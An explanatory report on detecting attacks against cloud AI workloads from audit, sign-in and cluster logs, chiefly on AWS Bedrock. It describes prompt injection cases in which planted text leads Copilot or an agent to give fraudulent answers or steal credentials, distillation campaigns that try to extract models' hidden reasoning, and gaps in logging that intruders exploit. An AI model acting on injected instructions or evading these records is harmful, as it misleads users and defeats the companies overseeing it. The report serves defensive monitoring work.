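# Detecting Attacks on AI Workloads from Cloud and Identity Logs

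## Cloud identities, audit logs and behavioural detection

Cloud providers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud rent computers, storage and software to other companies over the internet. Many businesses use them to run artificial intelligence (AI), either by installing a model on rented machines or by paying for each request to a model that the provider already operates. The term *AI workload* covers hosted model services, training and inference machines, data pipelines, storage, and the accounts that operate them.

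Intruders attack AI workloads for their computing power, model files or data, or as a way into the rest of a company's network. They usually get in with a stolen or misused credential, then act through an account that the cloud already trusts. Defenders look for these intruders in the records that cloud providers and sign-in systems keep of what each account does. Records that systems produce about their own activity are called *telemetry*. The most important kind here is the *audit log*, a provider's record of who made which request, when, from where and with what result. Amazon's audit log is CloudTrail.

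### An ordinary request

Suppose a company has built a program that answers employees' questions using its documents. The program finds relevant passages in the company's files and sends them with the question to a large language model, which writes the answer. The model runs in Amazon Bedrock, an AWS service that offers models from several developers. Azure and Google have their own versions of nearly everything described below, under other names.

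The employee and the program each need an *identity*, an account that can act in a cloud. The employee has a human identity. She signs in with a password and preferably a second factor, and the sign-in service records the sign-in. The program has a *machine identity*, which software uses with no person present.

This program runs under Kubernetes, software that runs containers across many machines. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs. Kubernetes groups containers into pods and chooses which machine, or node, runs each pod. The set of machines is called a cluster. Machine identities inside a cluster are *service accounts*, which Kubernetes' *Service Accounts* defines as "a type of non-human account". If nobody assigns a service account to a pod, Kubernetes assigns a default one with almost no permissions.

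A service account belongs to its cluster, and Bedrock is outside the cluster, so the program has to assume a *role* to reach it. A role is an identity that has permissions but, according to AWS's *IAM roles*, no password or access keys of its own. Another identity assumes the role and receives credentials for that session only. That identity can be a person's user account, another role, an AWS service, or an outsider whom an external sign-in service has authenticated. Since one role can assume another, a single action may have a chain of identities behind it.

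Credentials are either long-term or temporary. A *long-term key* works until someone revokes it, so one copied from an old configuration file may still work a year later. Temporary credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, according to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, after which AWS stops accepting them. A stolen temporary credential is therefore useless by the next day, but a thief who still controls the machine can request a new one just as the program does.

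The document-search program gets its temporary credentials without any developer writing a secret into the code. AWS's *Understand how EKS Pod Identity works* sets out the sequence for EKS, Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes:

1. An administrator ties the program's service account to a role.
2. When the pod starts, the cluster gives it a token that lasts 24 hours and the address of an agent, a small helper program on the same node.
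3. The agent obtains temporary credentials for the role from AWS.
4. The AWS software library inside the program collects those credentials from the agent.

Another arrangement does without the agent. The library sends the pod's signed token to Amazon's token service, which returns temporary credentials for the role.

Both arrangements have weaknesses. The library searches for credentials in a fixed order and stops at the first valid ones, so a program may keep using a forgotten long-term key even after an administrator has set up the role that should replace it. AWS's *IAM roles for service accounts* warns that, unless administrators restrict access to the service that gives a node its credentials, a container in a pod can also obtain the node's role, and perhaps the roles of other pods on that node.

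Once it has credentials, the program sends its question. The library uses the secret to compute a signature over the contents of the request, which carries the signature but not the secret. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the results. If they match, AWS accepts that the request comes from the role. This step is *authentication*. If someone alters the request on the way, the signatures no longer match. In most cases AWS also refuses a request that arrives more than five minutes after its time stamp, which stops an eavesdropper from resending an old one. A matching signature shows that the sender had the secret, but AWS cannot tell at this step whether the sender is the company's program or someone who copied the secret.

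The next step is *authorisation*, which determines whether the role may perform the requested action. Amazon's Identity and Access Management service (IAM) compares the company's policies with the action, the resource, the requesting identity and some circumstances of the request, such as the network address and the time. AWS's *How IAM works* explains that IAM denies requests by default. A policy that explicitly allows the action overrides the default, provided that any organisation-wide limits also allow it, but a single explicit denial overrides every permission. A careful company would let the document-search role query only one model and read only one store of files, so IAM would deny any attempt to delete the files with that role. But if a thief used the role to query the permitted model, IAM would approve the request as it would the program's own, unless the company had written a condition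 into the policy that the thief's request failed to meet.

When a company uses a model through Bedrock, the machine that answers belongs to Amazon. Amazon keeps copies of each developer's software in what AWS's *Data protection* calls Model Deployment Accounts, one per developer in each region, which the Bedrock team owns and operates. (An AWS account is an isolated area of the cloud that can hold many identities, and each customer has at least one.) Developers have no access to the Model Deployment Accounts or to the prompts that pass through them, although AWS now offers certain models only under a setting that lets Amazon share prompts and answers with the developer. Because the company cannot install monitoring software on the machine that answers, it depends on the records that Amazon makes for it.

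### Which systems keep a record

When someone sends a question to a model on Amazon Bedrock, CloudTrail records who made the request, when, and from which network address, along with details such as the model's name, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. The entry does not include the text of the question or the answer. A separate log, model invocation logging, can record the full request and response, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*, but the AWS customer has to configure it.

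The employee does not appear in the entry either. The entry records the program's role, in a session that may have begun hours before she typed anything. To connect her with the model's answer, an investigator needs the record of her sign-in and the program's own log, if its developers set one up. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (Manivannan and Alharthi, 2026) describes the same difficulty with attackers. When a user account assumes a role, it receives a temporary credential, and CloudTrail attributes the action to that credential, but defenders need to know which long-lived account to disable.

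Most cloud services have two interfaces, and whether an action is recorded depends partly on which one is used. Customers use the *control plane* to create, configure and delete resources and to grant permissions. They use the *data plane* to work with those resources. AWS's *Control planes and data planes* traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets and the control plane sets and distributes the rules for moving them. In the example, the administrator used the control plane to tie the role to the service account, and the program uses the data plane when it reads the company's files.

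CloudTrail roughly follows this division. It logs control-plane actions, which it calls management events, by default. It logs data-plane actions, or data events, only if the customer turns them on and pays for them, because they are often very numerous. The program may therefore read ten thousand files without any of those reads appearing in the default log.

Sending a question to a model counts as use, so it belongs to the data plane by the definition above, but Bedrock logs the most common model calls, including InvokeModel and Converse, as management events. A company therefore gets a record of these calls without configuring anything, but only at one of Bedrock's two endpoints. At the newer endpoint, model calls are data events, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, so a company that moves its program there without changing its log settings stops getting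 these records.

### Three ways to raise an alarm

Audit logs contain far too many entries for people to read, so detection software goes through them and raises *alerts*, notices to security staff that something deserves a look. GuardDuty, Amazon's detection service, reads CloudTrail continuously. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists its alerts about identities, and the advice for almost every one says that the credentials may be compromised if the activity is unexpected. Someone who knows the company has to judge whether the activity was expected.

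Some alerts come from matching log entries against a list of file fingerprints, web domains and network addresses already known to be malicious. GuardDuty, for example, raises an alert when a request comes from an address on a threat list. The method is simple and its matches are easy to understand, but attackers can change their addresses and files with little effort. *TTP-Based Hunting* (Daszczyszak, Ellis and colleagues, 2019), a report from the American research organisation MITRE, calls such signatures brittle. It adds that a list often depends on somebody having caught the same attacker elsewhere, after the damage there was done.

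Other alerts come from fixed rules about behaviour, which use neither a list of known attackers nor the account's history. GuardDuty raises one whenever someone uses the root login, the all-powerful identity that comes with every AWS account, and another when someone switches off the logging of Bedrock prompts. Daszczyszak and colleagues favour this approach. They argue that attackers can choose from countless addresses but relatively few techniques, because the technology they have broken into limits what they can do and new techniques are hard to invent. MITRE, which published their report, has some stake in this conclusion because it maintains ATT&CK, the widely used public catalogue of those techniques. But the reasoning carries over well to a cloud, where the provider publishes the full set of possible requests. Rules can also raise false alarms, because administrators use the root login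 and switch off logs for routine reasons. The report tells defenders to learn what harmless activity sets off each rule on their own network and to adjust for it.

The remaining method is to measure departure from a *baseline*, a statistical description of what an identity, or a group of similar ones, normally does. GuardDuty's anomaly alerts, for example, come from a machine-learning model that weighs factors such as who made a request, from where, and which operation it was. This method doesn't require anyone to foresee the particular attack. Its drawbacks, according to Daszczyszak and colleagues in 2019, include high false positive rates, the cost of collecting enough data, and alerts that give analysts little idea of why they were raised. They write that defining normal behaviour on company networks "is often a futile exercise", because the combined harmless activity of software, administrators,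 developers and everyday users varies too much over time and across the network. A single program that sends the same kind of request to the same model all day may be easier to describe, which gives some hope of better results but doesn't prove that the method would achieve them.

*Behavioural detection* here covers both fixed rules and baselines, since both respond to what an identity does. In practice, the two are often combined. MITRE ATT&CK's *Behavioral Detection of Remote Cloud Logins via Valid Accounts* (2025) looks for a login from an atypical place or program, followed by a survey or alteration of the company's cloud resources. The sequence is a fixed rule, but deciding whether a login is atypical requires a baseline. GuardDuty also combines the two. It raises an alert when a rented server's temporary credentials are used from an address outside AWS, but if the activity from that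 address continues, the machine-learning model comes to treat it as expected and the alerts stop. This spares companies with unusual networks from daily alerts about normal activity, but it could also stop alerts about an intruder if nobody followed up on the first one.

If someone copies the document-search program's temporary credentials and uses them from a laptop elsewhere, lists of known malicious files and addresses won't reveal it, because the intruder uses no malicious file and connects from a freshly rented address. AWS verifies the signature, IAM confirms that the role may query the model, and Bedrock returns an answer, all as designed. AWS's *Resource Hijacking*, part of Amazon's catalogue of attack techniques, gives control of an identity with the right permissions as the precondition for abusing Bedrock. The intruder's later steps can look equally ordinary. Manivannan and Alharthi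 point out that developers and automated programs also list files, read them and check which identity they are using.

Matching against lists sometimes catches misuse of a valid credential. The thief may use an address already known to be malicious, or Amazon may have already identified the key as compromised, in which case GuardDuty has an alert for its use. If nobody has flagged the address or the key beforehand, the defender has to rely on behaviour. A rule that this role's credentials should never appear outside the cluster would expose the thief's laptop, and so might a baseline in which the role has only ever called from a few addresses. Neither would detect an intruder who sends requests from inside the pod, because the address would not be new. The defender would then have to examine what the role requests and how much of it.

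## Why the evidence lies outside the model

A thief who queries a hosted model with a stolen credential leaves traces in the audit log and none in the model. Companies that sell cloud and identity monitoring conclude that defenders of AI workloads should look first at what identities do. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The cloud service checks the caller's signature and permissions before it passes a prompt to the model. The credential never reaches the model.
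2. The model computes its answer from the text it receives, so it treats the same prompt in the same way whoever sent it.
3. Answering doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine its behaviour. Nobody can learn from the weights who called the model, or how often.
4. Intruders want computing power, weights, data or a foothold in the network, all of which lie behind permissions. They have to use an identity that holds those permissions or acquire one.
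5. The cloud records the use of permissions, so the evidence is in its records.

The argument holds for identical prompts, but a thief seldom sends the same prompts as the victim. The document-search program sends passages from company files with each question, whereas somebody who has bought stolen access may ask for anything. Stored prompts would show the difference, but they are often missing. In *Securing Cloud AI Deployments* (2025), Zack Abzug, who manages data science at Vectra AI, a seller of network, cloud and identity detection, writes that intruders find out which models an account can use and then switch off prompt logging. AWS adds that intruders who start using models in an account with no AI applications don't usually turn on prompt logging. CloudTrail still records the calls at Bedrock's older endpoint, but it labels them read-only, so an investigator who filters the log for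 changes will miss them.

If an intruder alters a model's weights, comparing them with a trusted copy shows that the file changed, but not who changed it. Running the model may not reveal the change, because an altered model can behave normally except on inputs the attacker has chosen, according to MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

Intruders don't always need a cloud permission either. One who already runs code on a training machine can read the weights from its local disk without sending a request to the cloud provider, so the audit log has no entry for it. Network flow records may show the copy leaving, but MITRE notes that thieves sometimes limit the size of their transfers.

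Even when the records exist, each entry may look legitimate. *What the Hugging Face Incident Teaches Us About Behavioral Detection* (Patel, 2026) gives examples from the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They include issuing a token and enrolling a machine in the company's private network. Snehal Patel, Vectra's chief product officer, argues that defenders also have to know what came before and after each action.

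### ATT&CK and ATLAS

Security teams use MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue and its companion ATLAS to decide which attacks to look for. ATT&CK sorts attacks into *tactics*, an attacker's aims at each stage, and *techniques*, the ways of achieving them. The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks and clouds (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026). ATLAS applies the same scheme to AI. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) justify a separate catalogue by arguing that traditional security models remain essential but miss some ways into AI systems.

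Of the 16 tactics in ATLAS, 14 refer to a counterpart in ATT&CK, including initial access, credential access, lateral movement (going from one compromised account or machine to others) and exfiltration (removing stolen data). The other two are AI Model Access, which ranges from sending queries to knowing a model's full internal structure, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparations such as training a stand-in model to practise on. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a training company, claims that in these two areas "a host-and-network threat model has nothing useful to say". The claim is too strong for AI Model Access, because an attacker may reach a model by breaking into the system that houses it, which leaves ordinary traces. It is more convincing for AI Attack Staging, because an attacker can do some of that work offline.

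The catalogues also share individual techniques. The ATLAS entry on valid accounts links to ATT&CK's and says that a stolen credential may let an intruder change models or data during development. MITRE gives theft "via traditional cyber means" one sentence and refers the reader to ATT&CK. The ATLAS entry on lateral movement is more specific. It lists places an intruder may move to, including model registries (stores of finished models), notebooks and training pipelines, and notes that AI agents commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

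A tactic is an aim, and attackers can often achieve the same aim either through the model or around it. Under exfiltration, for example, ATLAS lists both conventional file theft and extraction through queries. The 14 shared tactics therefore don't show that seven-eighths of attacks on AI are ordinary intrusions. The number of techniques also doesn't measure how often attackers use them. Security companies supply some of the entries, so the contents partly reflect what those companies study. CrowdStrike was among 16 contributors to the project that Cunningham and Dotter describe, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Akto, which sells controls for AI agents, reports that another security company, Zenity, contributed 14 on agents in October 2025.

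The division between the catalogues is also changing. ATT&CK already covers *LLMjacking*, the use of stolen credentials to run large language models at the victim's expense. It suggests looking for heavy use of a service from unauthorised regions or under unusual identity conditions. The October 2026 version added more techniques related to AI. A defender worried about stolen access to models can start with ATT&CK, but needs ATLAS for poisoned training data or extraction through queries.

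### Where each attack leaves evidence

The table lists where an investigator could look for evidence of seven kinds of attack. Many of these records exist only if the company has turned on logging for them. A *data pipeline* is the series of programs that collects and prepares data for a model, and *guardrails* are filters on a model's inputs and outputs.

| Attack | Cloud and identity records | Other evidence |
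|---|---|---|
| Stolen access to a hosted model | Sign-ins, model calls, changes to logging, requests for higher usage limits | Stored prompts and answers; the bill |
| Copying of weights | Reads from cloud storage; use of roles that can reach the weights | Network flow records; file-access records on the machine |
| Changed training data or guardrails | Writes to storage; changes to guardrail settings | Differences from a trusted copy; altered answers |
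| Compromise of a data pipeline | New or altered jobs; unusual use of the pipeline's role | Code history; records of programs that ran on the machines |
| Prompt injection | The agent's requests, if it acts | Prompt text; documents the model read; the agent's own log |
| Extraction of a model through ordinary queries | The model provider's records of accounts, addresses, payments and volume | Repetitive prompts across many accounts |
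| Poisoning of public data before collection | Usually only a normal download | Differences from the publisher's original; perhaps altered answers |

The argument from permissions works well for stolen model access, theft of weights from cloud storage, and tampering inside a company's own cloud, because in each case the intruder has to act through an identity.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows them. The attacker needs no stolen credential, because the application reads the text under its own identity. Zenity Labs describes an ATLAS case study in which an employee asks Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, for a supplier's bank details. An outsider with no compromised account manipulates the exchange so that Copilot gives a fraudulent response. If the employee then paid the wrong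 party, the sign-in and cloud records would show an employee doing an ordinary task.

Audit logs become useful if the manipulated model belongs to an agent that can act. Akto describes an attack that starts with prompt injection and leads to credential theft once the agent's tools reach an ordinary system. At that point the cloud records a request from the agent's identity. The security site Tech Jacks Solutions recommends an alert whenever such an identity reads secrets or storage outside its usual scope. It also recommends examining logs from the gateway, the program through which requests reach the model, because these can hold the injected text. An investigator needs the prompt to learn why the agent acted as it did, since the audit log shows only its actions.

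Extraction through ordinary queries doesn't require a break-in either. The attacker sends a model many questions and trains another model on the answers. AI companies call this *distillation* and also use it legitimately to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts had working credentials, and a single request could look harmless. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its reasoning. The pattern became clear only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic attributed the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata and signs of shared infrastructure.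 DeepSeek's accounts, for example, had common payment methods and synchronised traffic.

Account records were therefore essential here, as the infrastructure argument implies, but so was the content of the prompts. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend using both. They tell model providers to watch for suspicious prompts, usage out of proportion to a subscription, and new accounts that immediately run at their maximum. They also advise providers to compare records with cloud platforms and companies that resell access, because the distillers spread their requests to avoid detection by any one company.

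In some campaigns, the prompt is the means of attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who tried to extract the internal reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before answering, which the company withholds from users. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models and did not break encryption or compromise a database, so a search for unauthorised access to storage would have found nothing.

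Anthropic has some evidence that defences which read prompts can work against distillation. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early signs that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by around 90 to 99 percent. One method is a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. The classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1 percent of harmless requests, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Both figures come from Anthropic, and the reduction is for several defences working together, so it doesn't show how much the classifier achieved alone. Anthropic can also compare prompts across all its customers' accounts, which a company that rents a model cannot do.

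Poisoning of public data may leave no useful evidence in either the model's prompts or the victim's cloud logs. Publishers often distribute large datasets as lists of web addresses, and each company that uses the list downloads the items itself. MITRE describes how an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace the items with poisoned ones. The victim's pipeline then downloads them under its usual identity and schedule. The attacker sends no hostile prompt and never touches the victim's cloud. If the publisher supplied a digital fingerprint of each item, checking the downloads against the fingerprints would reveal the substitution. Otherwise the company may learn of it only from the trained model's answers, possibly long after the download.

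### Prompts or infrastructure

In December 2025, the security company CrowdStrike released Falcon AI Detection and Response, which inspects prompts, answers and agents' actions, and can block them. In its press release, CrowdStrike (2025) called prompts "the new malware" and said it knew of more than 180 prompt injection techniques. That number suggests how varied the attacks are, but it doesn't show how often attackers use these techniques or how many the product stops. In a blog post the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) claimed "high detection efficacy" without giving a figure.

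The comparison with malware is useful for prompt injection, where the hostile instructions are in the text, but not for stolen access, where a thief may ask an innocent question that someone else pays for. Even hostile prompts are easy to reword, so a list of known ones would have the same weakness as a list of known malicious files.

CrowdStrike also has a reason to read prompts because employees, as well as intruders, can expose data. It cites a survey in which 45 percent of employees said they used AI tools without informing their manager. An employee who pastes confidential data into an outside chatbot makes no request to the company's own cloud, so the audit log has no record of it. Software in the browser could catch this, and CrowdStrike sells an extension that does so.

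In a Vectra post, Patel argues that attackers can keep changing their exploits and tools but still have to find their way around, obtain credentials and privileges, and reach something valuable. *AI Is Now the Attack Surface* (Cardiet, 2025), another Vectra post, gives the example of a valid user who runs unauthorised jobs on Bedrock. This looks like normal use to tools that examine files or individual computers.

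Cardiet's list of incidents that older tools miss also includes a chatbot that leaks sensitive information in response to crafted prompts, and a subtle change to training data that distorts a model's later answers. These fit Vectra's case less well. Cardiet says Vectra's product detects suspicious access to AI services, attempts to evade logging, and unusual patterns of use. Detecting these activities could expose the unauthorised jobs, but a leaking chatbot may show none of them, and neither may a small edit made by an identity that edits the data every day. Abzug's overview of Vectra's coverage also lists prompt injection, without explaining how identity and usage records would reveal it.

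CrowdStrike's and Vectra's commercial positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. CrowdStrike also sells cloud and identity monitoring, and its blog post calls prompt monitoring "just one part" of its approach. It can profit from selling both, whereas Vectra has more reason to insist that identity and network behaviour is what counts. Neither company's statements include a test of the two methods on the same attacks.

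Without such a test, a company has to choose based on what its AI workload can do. If the workload can't change anything, like the document-search assistant, an attacker is more likely to get in with a stolen credential, so audit logs are the better first investment. An agent that reads email from strangers and can send money needs its prompts recorded as well, because an attacker can direct it without stealing a credential.

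## What cloud and identity logs record, and what they leave out

Logs record an intrusion only if they were on when it happened. Some start automatically when a company opens a cloud account, but others start only when somebody turns them on, and they don't include earlier events.

### Management events and data events

CloudTrail records management events, including most model calls at Bedrock's older endpoint, from the day a customer opens an AWS account. AWS lets customers search the last 90 days of these events free of charge, one region at a time. (A region is a set of data centres in one part of the world.)

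To keep events for longer, a customer creates a *trail*, which copies them into the customer's own storage, where by default they stay indefinitely. AWS delivers one copy of management events free and charges $2 per 100,000 events for further copies. An intruder with enough permissions can stop or delete the trail, but the 90-day history continues. It is unclear whether that history includes model calls. AWS says in its FAQ that the history covers only actions that change something, but in its catalogue of attack techniques it classes Bedrock calls as read-only and tells investigators to look for them in the history. A customer can avoid this uncertainty by creating a trail that includes read-only events.

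Customers have to turn on data events, which include reads of individual stored files and so could show someone copying a model's weights out of storage. In Bedrock, data events also include calls to agents and searches of a knowledge base, a collection of documents that a model can use. AWS charges $0.10 per 100,000 events, so recording ten million file reads costs $10, plus storage and analysis. Customers can limit recording to certain storage locations, such as the one that holds a model's weights.

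A data event records an action but doesn't necessarily include the data involved. In one of AWS's sample events, Bedrock blocked an input after two guardrails checked it. One guardrail detected violent content and the other detected an email address. The event doesn't include the input text or the email address, or show which guardrail detected which.

AWS says CloudTrail typically delivers an event within five minutes of the request, but doesn't guarantee it. Cox (2023), in *How fast is CloudTrail today?*, measured a week of deliveries in the accounts of Tracebit, a company that sells decoys for catching intruders. The average delay was about two and a half minutes, and 99 percent of events arrived within just over five minutes. Fewer than 1 in 3,000 took longer than ten minutes, but the slowest took over 16 hours, and Cox found no explanation for the very late events. In a region with little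 activity, nearly every event took the full five minutes. Cox suggests that CloudTrail collects events for five minutes before writing them to a file, and warns that other companies' workloads might give quite different results.

If an event is late, CloudTrail may add a field giving the reason, such as a delivery problem or an outage, according to AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for management, data, and network activity events*. Log files can also contain duplicates, and entries are in no specific order, so an investigator has to sort them by time to reconstruct the sequence of events.

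### One model call in CloudTrail

AWS publishes a sample record, with invented names and addresses, of a request to an image model on Bedrock. These are its main fields:

| Field | Value in the sample | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `eventTime` | 11 October 2023, 21:58:59 UTC | When AWS completed the request |
| `eventName` | InvokeModel | The requested action |
| `userIdentity.type` and `userName` | IAMUser, userxyz | A user account made the request, not a role |
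| `accessKeyId` | AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE | The identifier of the key that signed the request |
| `sourceIPAddress` | 192.0.2.0 | The network address the request came from |
| `userAgent` | Boto3/1.28.62, with macOS and Python versions | The client software, here Amazon's Python library on a Mac |
| `awsRegion` | us-west-2 | The region that received the request, in Oregon |
| `requestParameters.modelId` | stability.stable-diffusion-xl-v0 | The model |
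| `errorCode` | Absent | AWS reported no error |
| `clientProvidedHostHeader` | bedrock-runtime.us-west-2.amazonaws.com | The older Bedrock endpoint |

An AWS access key's identifier starts with AKIA if the key is long-term and ASIA if it is temporary. The log never includes the secret part of the key, and it may omit the identifier too for security reasons, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*.

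A call from the document-search program would instead have the identity type AssumedRole, and the record would give the role, the session name and the time when AWS issued the credentials. None of these necessarily identifies a person. In *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks* (2026), Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues traced sessions to the original accounts by following access keys and session names. Where that failed, they used the identifier in the event itself.

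Administrators can make it easier to trace a session to the original user if, before an intrusion, they require a *source identity*, a label for that user that must accompany the request to assume a role. AWS then includes the label in its records of the session's actions, even if one role assumes another.

The source address may belong to a rented server or a private network service rather than the sender's computer. If an AWS service makes the call for the customer, the field contains the service's name. The client software supplies its own description, so a thief can imitate the description that the victim's software sends. Bedrock can also pass a request to a model in a different region from the one recorded. Some records have a second field, `inferenceRegion`, for the region where the model ran.

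A log entry with no error code normally means that the request succeeded. But *Bedrock Slip* (Brucato, 2024), a report from the security company Sysdig, says that CloudTrail was recording some failed Bedrock calls exactly like successful ones. AWS quickly addressed the problem, according to Plushcap's summary of the report. In records from before the correction, an investigator may be unable to tell an attacker's failed calls from successful ones.

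The sample also marks the model call as not read-only, while AWS's attack catalogue lists it as read-only. Searches for model calls should therefore not filter on that field.

The sample doesn't show how much work the model did. Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and providers usually charge by the token. If a program receives the answer bit by bit as the model produces it, Bedrock logs a second event at the end with the token counts. One of AWS's examples has 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. The second event has the same action name, identity and address as the call, so an analyst who overlooks its different event type will count the call twice.

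### Calls made with a Bedrock API key

In 2025 AWS introduced Bedrock API keys. A program using one sends the key itself over an encrypted connection instead of signing each request. The key is a *bearer token*, meaning that whoever holds it can use it. AWS recommends these keys only where temporary credentials won't work, for example with packaged software that can't produce signatures.

AWS's *Securing Amazon Bedrock API keys* explains that CloudTrail sets `additionalEventData.callWithBearerToken` to true when a caller uses one of these keys at the older endpoint. CloudTrail doesn't log the key itself, according to AWS's *API keys*. The field therefore shows how the caller authenticated, but not whether the caller was authorized to use the key. It is most informative in a company that has never issued such keys, because any true value there needs an explanation.

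*A new type of long-lived key on AWS*, a post by the cloud security company Wiz, distinguishes long-term from short-term keys by the identity in the log record. A user account means the key is long-term, and a role means it is short-term. The type of key affects how long a thief can use a stolen copy. A long-term key can be set never to expire, and AWS's sample record of a key's creation shows a lifetime of 36,500 days, about a hundred years. A short-term key lasts at most 12 hours.

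CloudTrail records the creation of a long-term key. The customer's own computer generates a short-term key without contacting AWS, so AWS cannot list existing short-term keys, and CloudTrail has no record of one until its first use.

The keys can do more than query models. When someone creates a long-term key in Bedrock's web console, AWS creates a new user whose name begins with "BedrockAPIKey-" and gives that user a standard set of permissions. Wiz found that the set covers over half of all Bedrock privileges, including the ability to delete guardrails. Someone with a stolen key can also switch off prompt logging, according to *AWS Bedrock API Key Used for Destructive or Anti-Recovery Action*, a detection rule from Elastic, which sells log-search software. Wiz saw long-term keys in public code on GitHub within two weeks of their launch. AWS has since started scanning GitHub for these keys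 and restricting the users they belong to.

Events from Bedrock's newer endpoint have a different source name, and `callWithBearerToken` is in a different part of the record, `requestParameters`, beside a field for the type of key. A search written for the older endpoint will miss these events, even if the company pays to record them.

### Prompts and answers

AWS states that Bedrock's model invocation logging is off until a customer enables it. It then stores the full request and response, along with the time, the model, the token counts and the role or user that made the call. Requests and responses larger than 100 KB go into separate files, so a customer who sends the log only to CloudWatch, Amazon's log service, has to add a storage location for them.

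The fields AWS lists for this log don't include the caller's network address or client software. To learn where a suspicious prompt came from, an investigator has to find the matching CloudTrail entry. Both records have a request identifier, which should make the match possible.

The setting applies to one account in one region. Suppose a company turns it on only in Ireland, where the document-search program runs, and a thief uses the program's role to query a model in Oregon. CloudTrail records the call, but no log keeps the prompt.

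Invocation logging doesn't work at the newer endpoint, and CloudTrail doesn't record model calls there by default. A company can pay for CloudTrail to record the calls as data events, but to capture the text of prompts and responses, it needs to log them in its own program or in a gateway in front of the model.

### Sign-ins and tokens

When someone signs in to Amazon's web console, CloudTrail records a ConsoleLogin event, according to AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*. The event can show whether the person used a second factor. If the sign-in fails because the user name is wrong, AWS hides the text entered as the user name, since people sometimes type their password there by mistake.

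Many companies have employees sign in through a separate identity service, such as Microsoft Entra, so the evidence of how an intruder got in may be in that service's logs rather than the cloud's audit log. Entra keeps several sign-in logs. ManageEngine, which sells log management tools, lists one for people who sign in themselves and another for programs that use a person's credentials. Others cover *service principals*, which are Entra's identities for applications, and *managed identities*, whose credentials Azure manages.

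Microsoft keeps Entra's sign-in and audit logs for 7 days under a free licence and 30 days under the paid P1 and P2 licences. If nobody notices an intrusion for five weeks, the record of the sign-in that began it will be gone, unless the company has been copying its logs elsewhere.

The times in these logs don't always show when a sign-in happened. Microsoft groups entries from programs that sign in very often, so separate sign-ins may appear to have the same time. If Entra flags a sign-in as risky, the `TimeGenerated` field holds the time when Entra detected the risk, which can be later than the sign-in. Microsoft also hides part of the network address when it isn't confident that the user belongs to the company reading the log.

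Sign-in logs don't record what an identity does after signing in. A company can record some of that activity by logging requests to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs access users, mail and files, but collection starts only when the company enables it. A thief with a long-term AWS key doesn't need to sign in, so the evidence begins with the thief's first request signed with that key.

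### Clusters, network traffic and bills

Every Kubernetes cluster has an API server, through which people and programs start containers, read stored secrets and change permissions. Its audit log can record who made each request, which object it concerned and whether the server allowed it. If an intruder took over the document-search program's pod and used its service account to look for secrets, those requests would appear in the log. The log doesn't record commands run inside a container or questions the program sends to a model. Kubernetes writes no audit log until an administrator supplies an audit policy, and EKS customers have to turn on delivery of the log to CloudWatch.

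Network flow records, which a customer also has to turn on, describe traffic to and from the machines in the customer's private cloud network. They contain addresses, ports, times and the amount of data, but not the data itself. They may show stolen weights leaving a training machine, but they don't record queries that a thief sends to Bedrock from a laptop using a stolen credential, because that traffic never crosses the customer's network.

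AWS can also log requests sent from a private network to its services through a *VPC endpoint*, a private connection between the two. These logs include the action and the caller, which flow records omit, as well as requests that the endpoint's policy denied. They cost the same as data events and are also off by default.

Every paying customer has billing data, and an intruder's usage still appears in it if they switch off a log. A bill shows that spending on a service has risen, often broken down by region and type of usage, but it doesn't show the source address or the prompts. Billing data is also a slow way to discover a problem. AWS says companies often don't notice a faulty program making far too many requests until the monthly bill arrives, and a thief's requests could go unnoticed until then too.

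### Microsoft and Google

All three providers automatically record changes to a customer's cloud, but the customer has to turn on most records of its use. The providers differ on whether they classify a model call as a change or as use.

| Record | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to resources | On; 90 days free | On; 90 days | On; 400 days |
| Reads of stored files | Off | Off | Off for most services |
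| Calls to a hosted model | On at the older Bedrock endpoint, off at the newer | Off | Off |
| Prompts and answers | Off; unavailable at the newer endpoint | Off; needs a gateway | Off |
| Kubernetes audit log | Off | Off | On for changes |
| Network flow records | Off | Off | Off |

Azure records changes in the Activity log, which Microsoft collects automatically along with overall measurements of each service. nk0's *Audit Logs*, a practitioner's notes, says the Activity log is kept for 90 days. The *resource logs* record individual requests to a model. Azure generates these logs but doesn't store them until the customer creates a diagnostic setting, according to Microsoft's *Monitor Azure OpenAI*. With default settings, a company might see from the measurements that usage had jumped, but it couldn't find out who was responsible.

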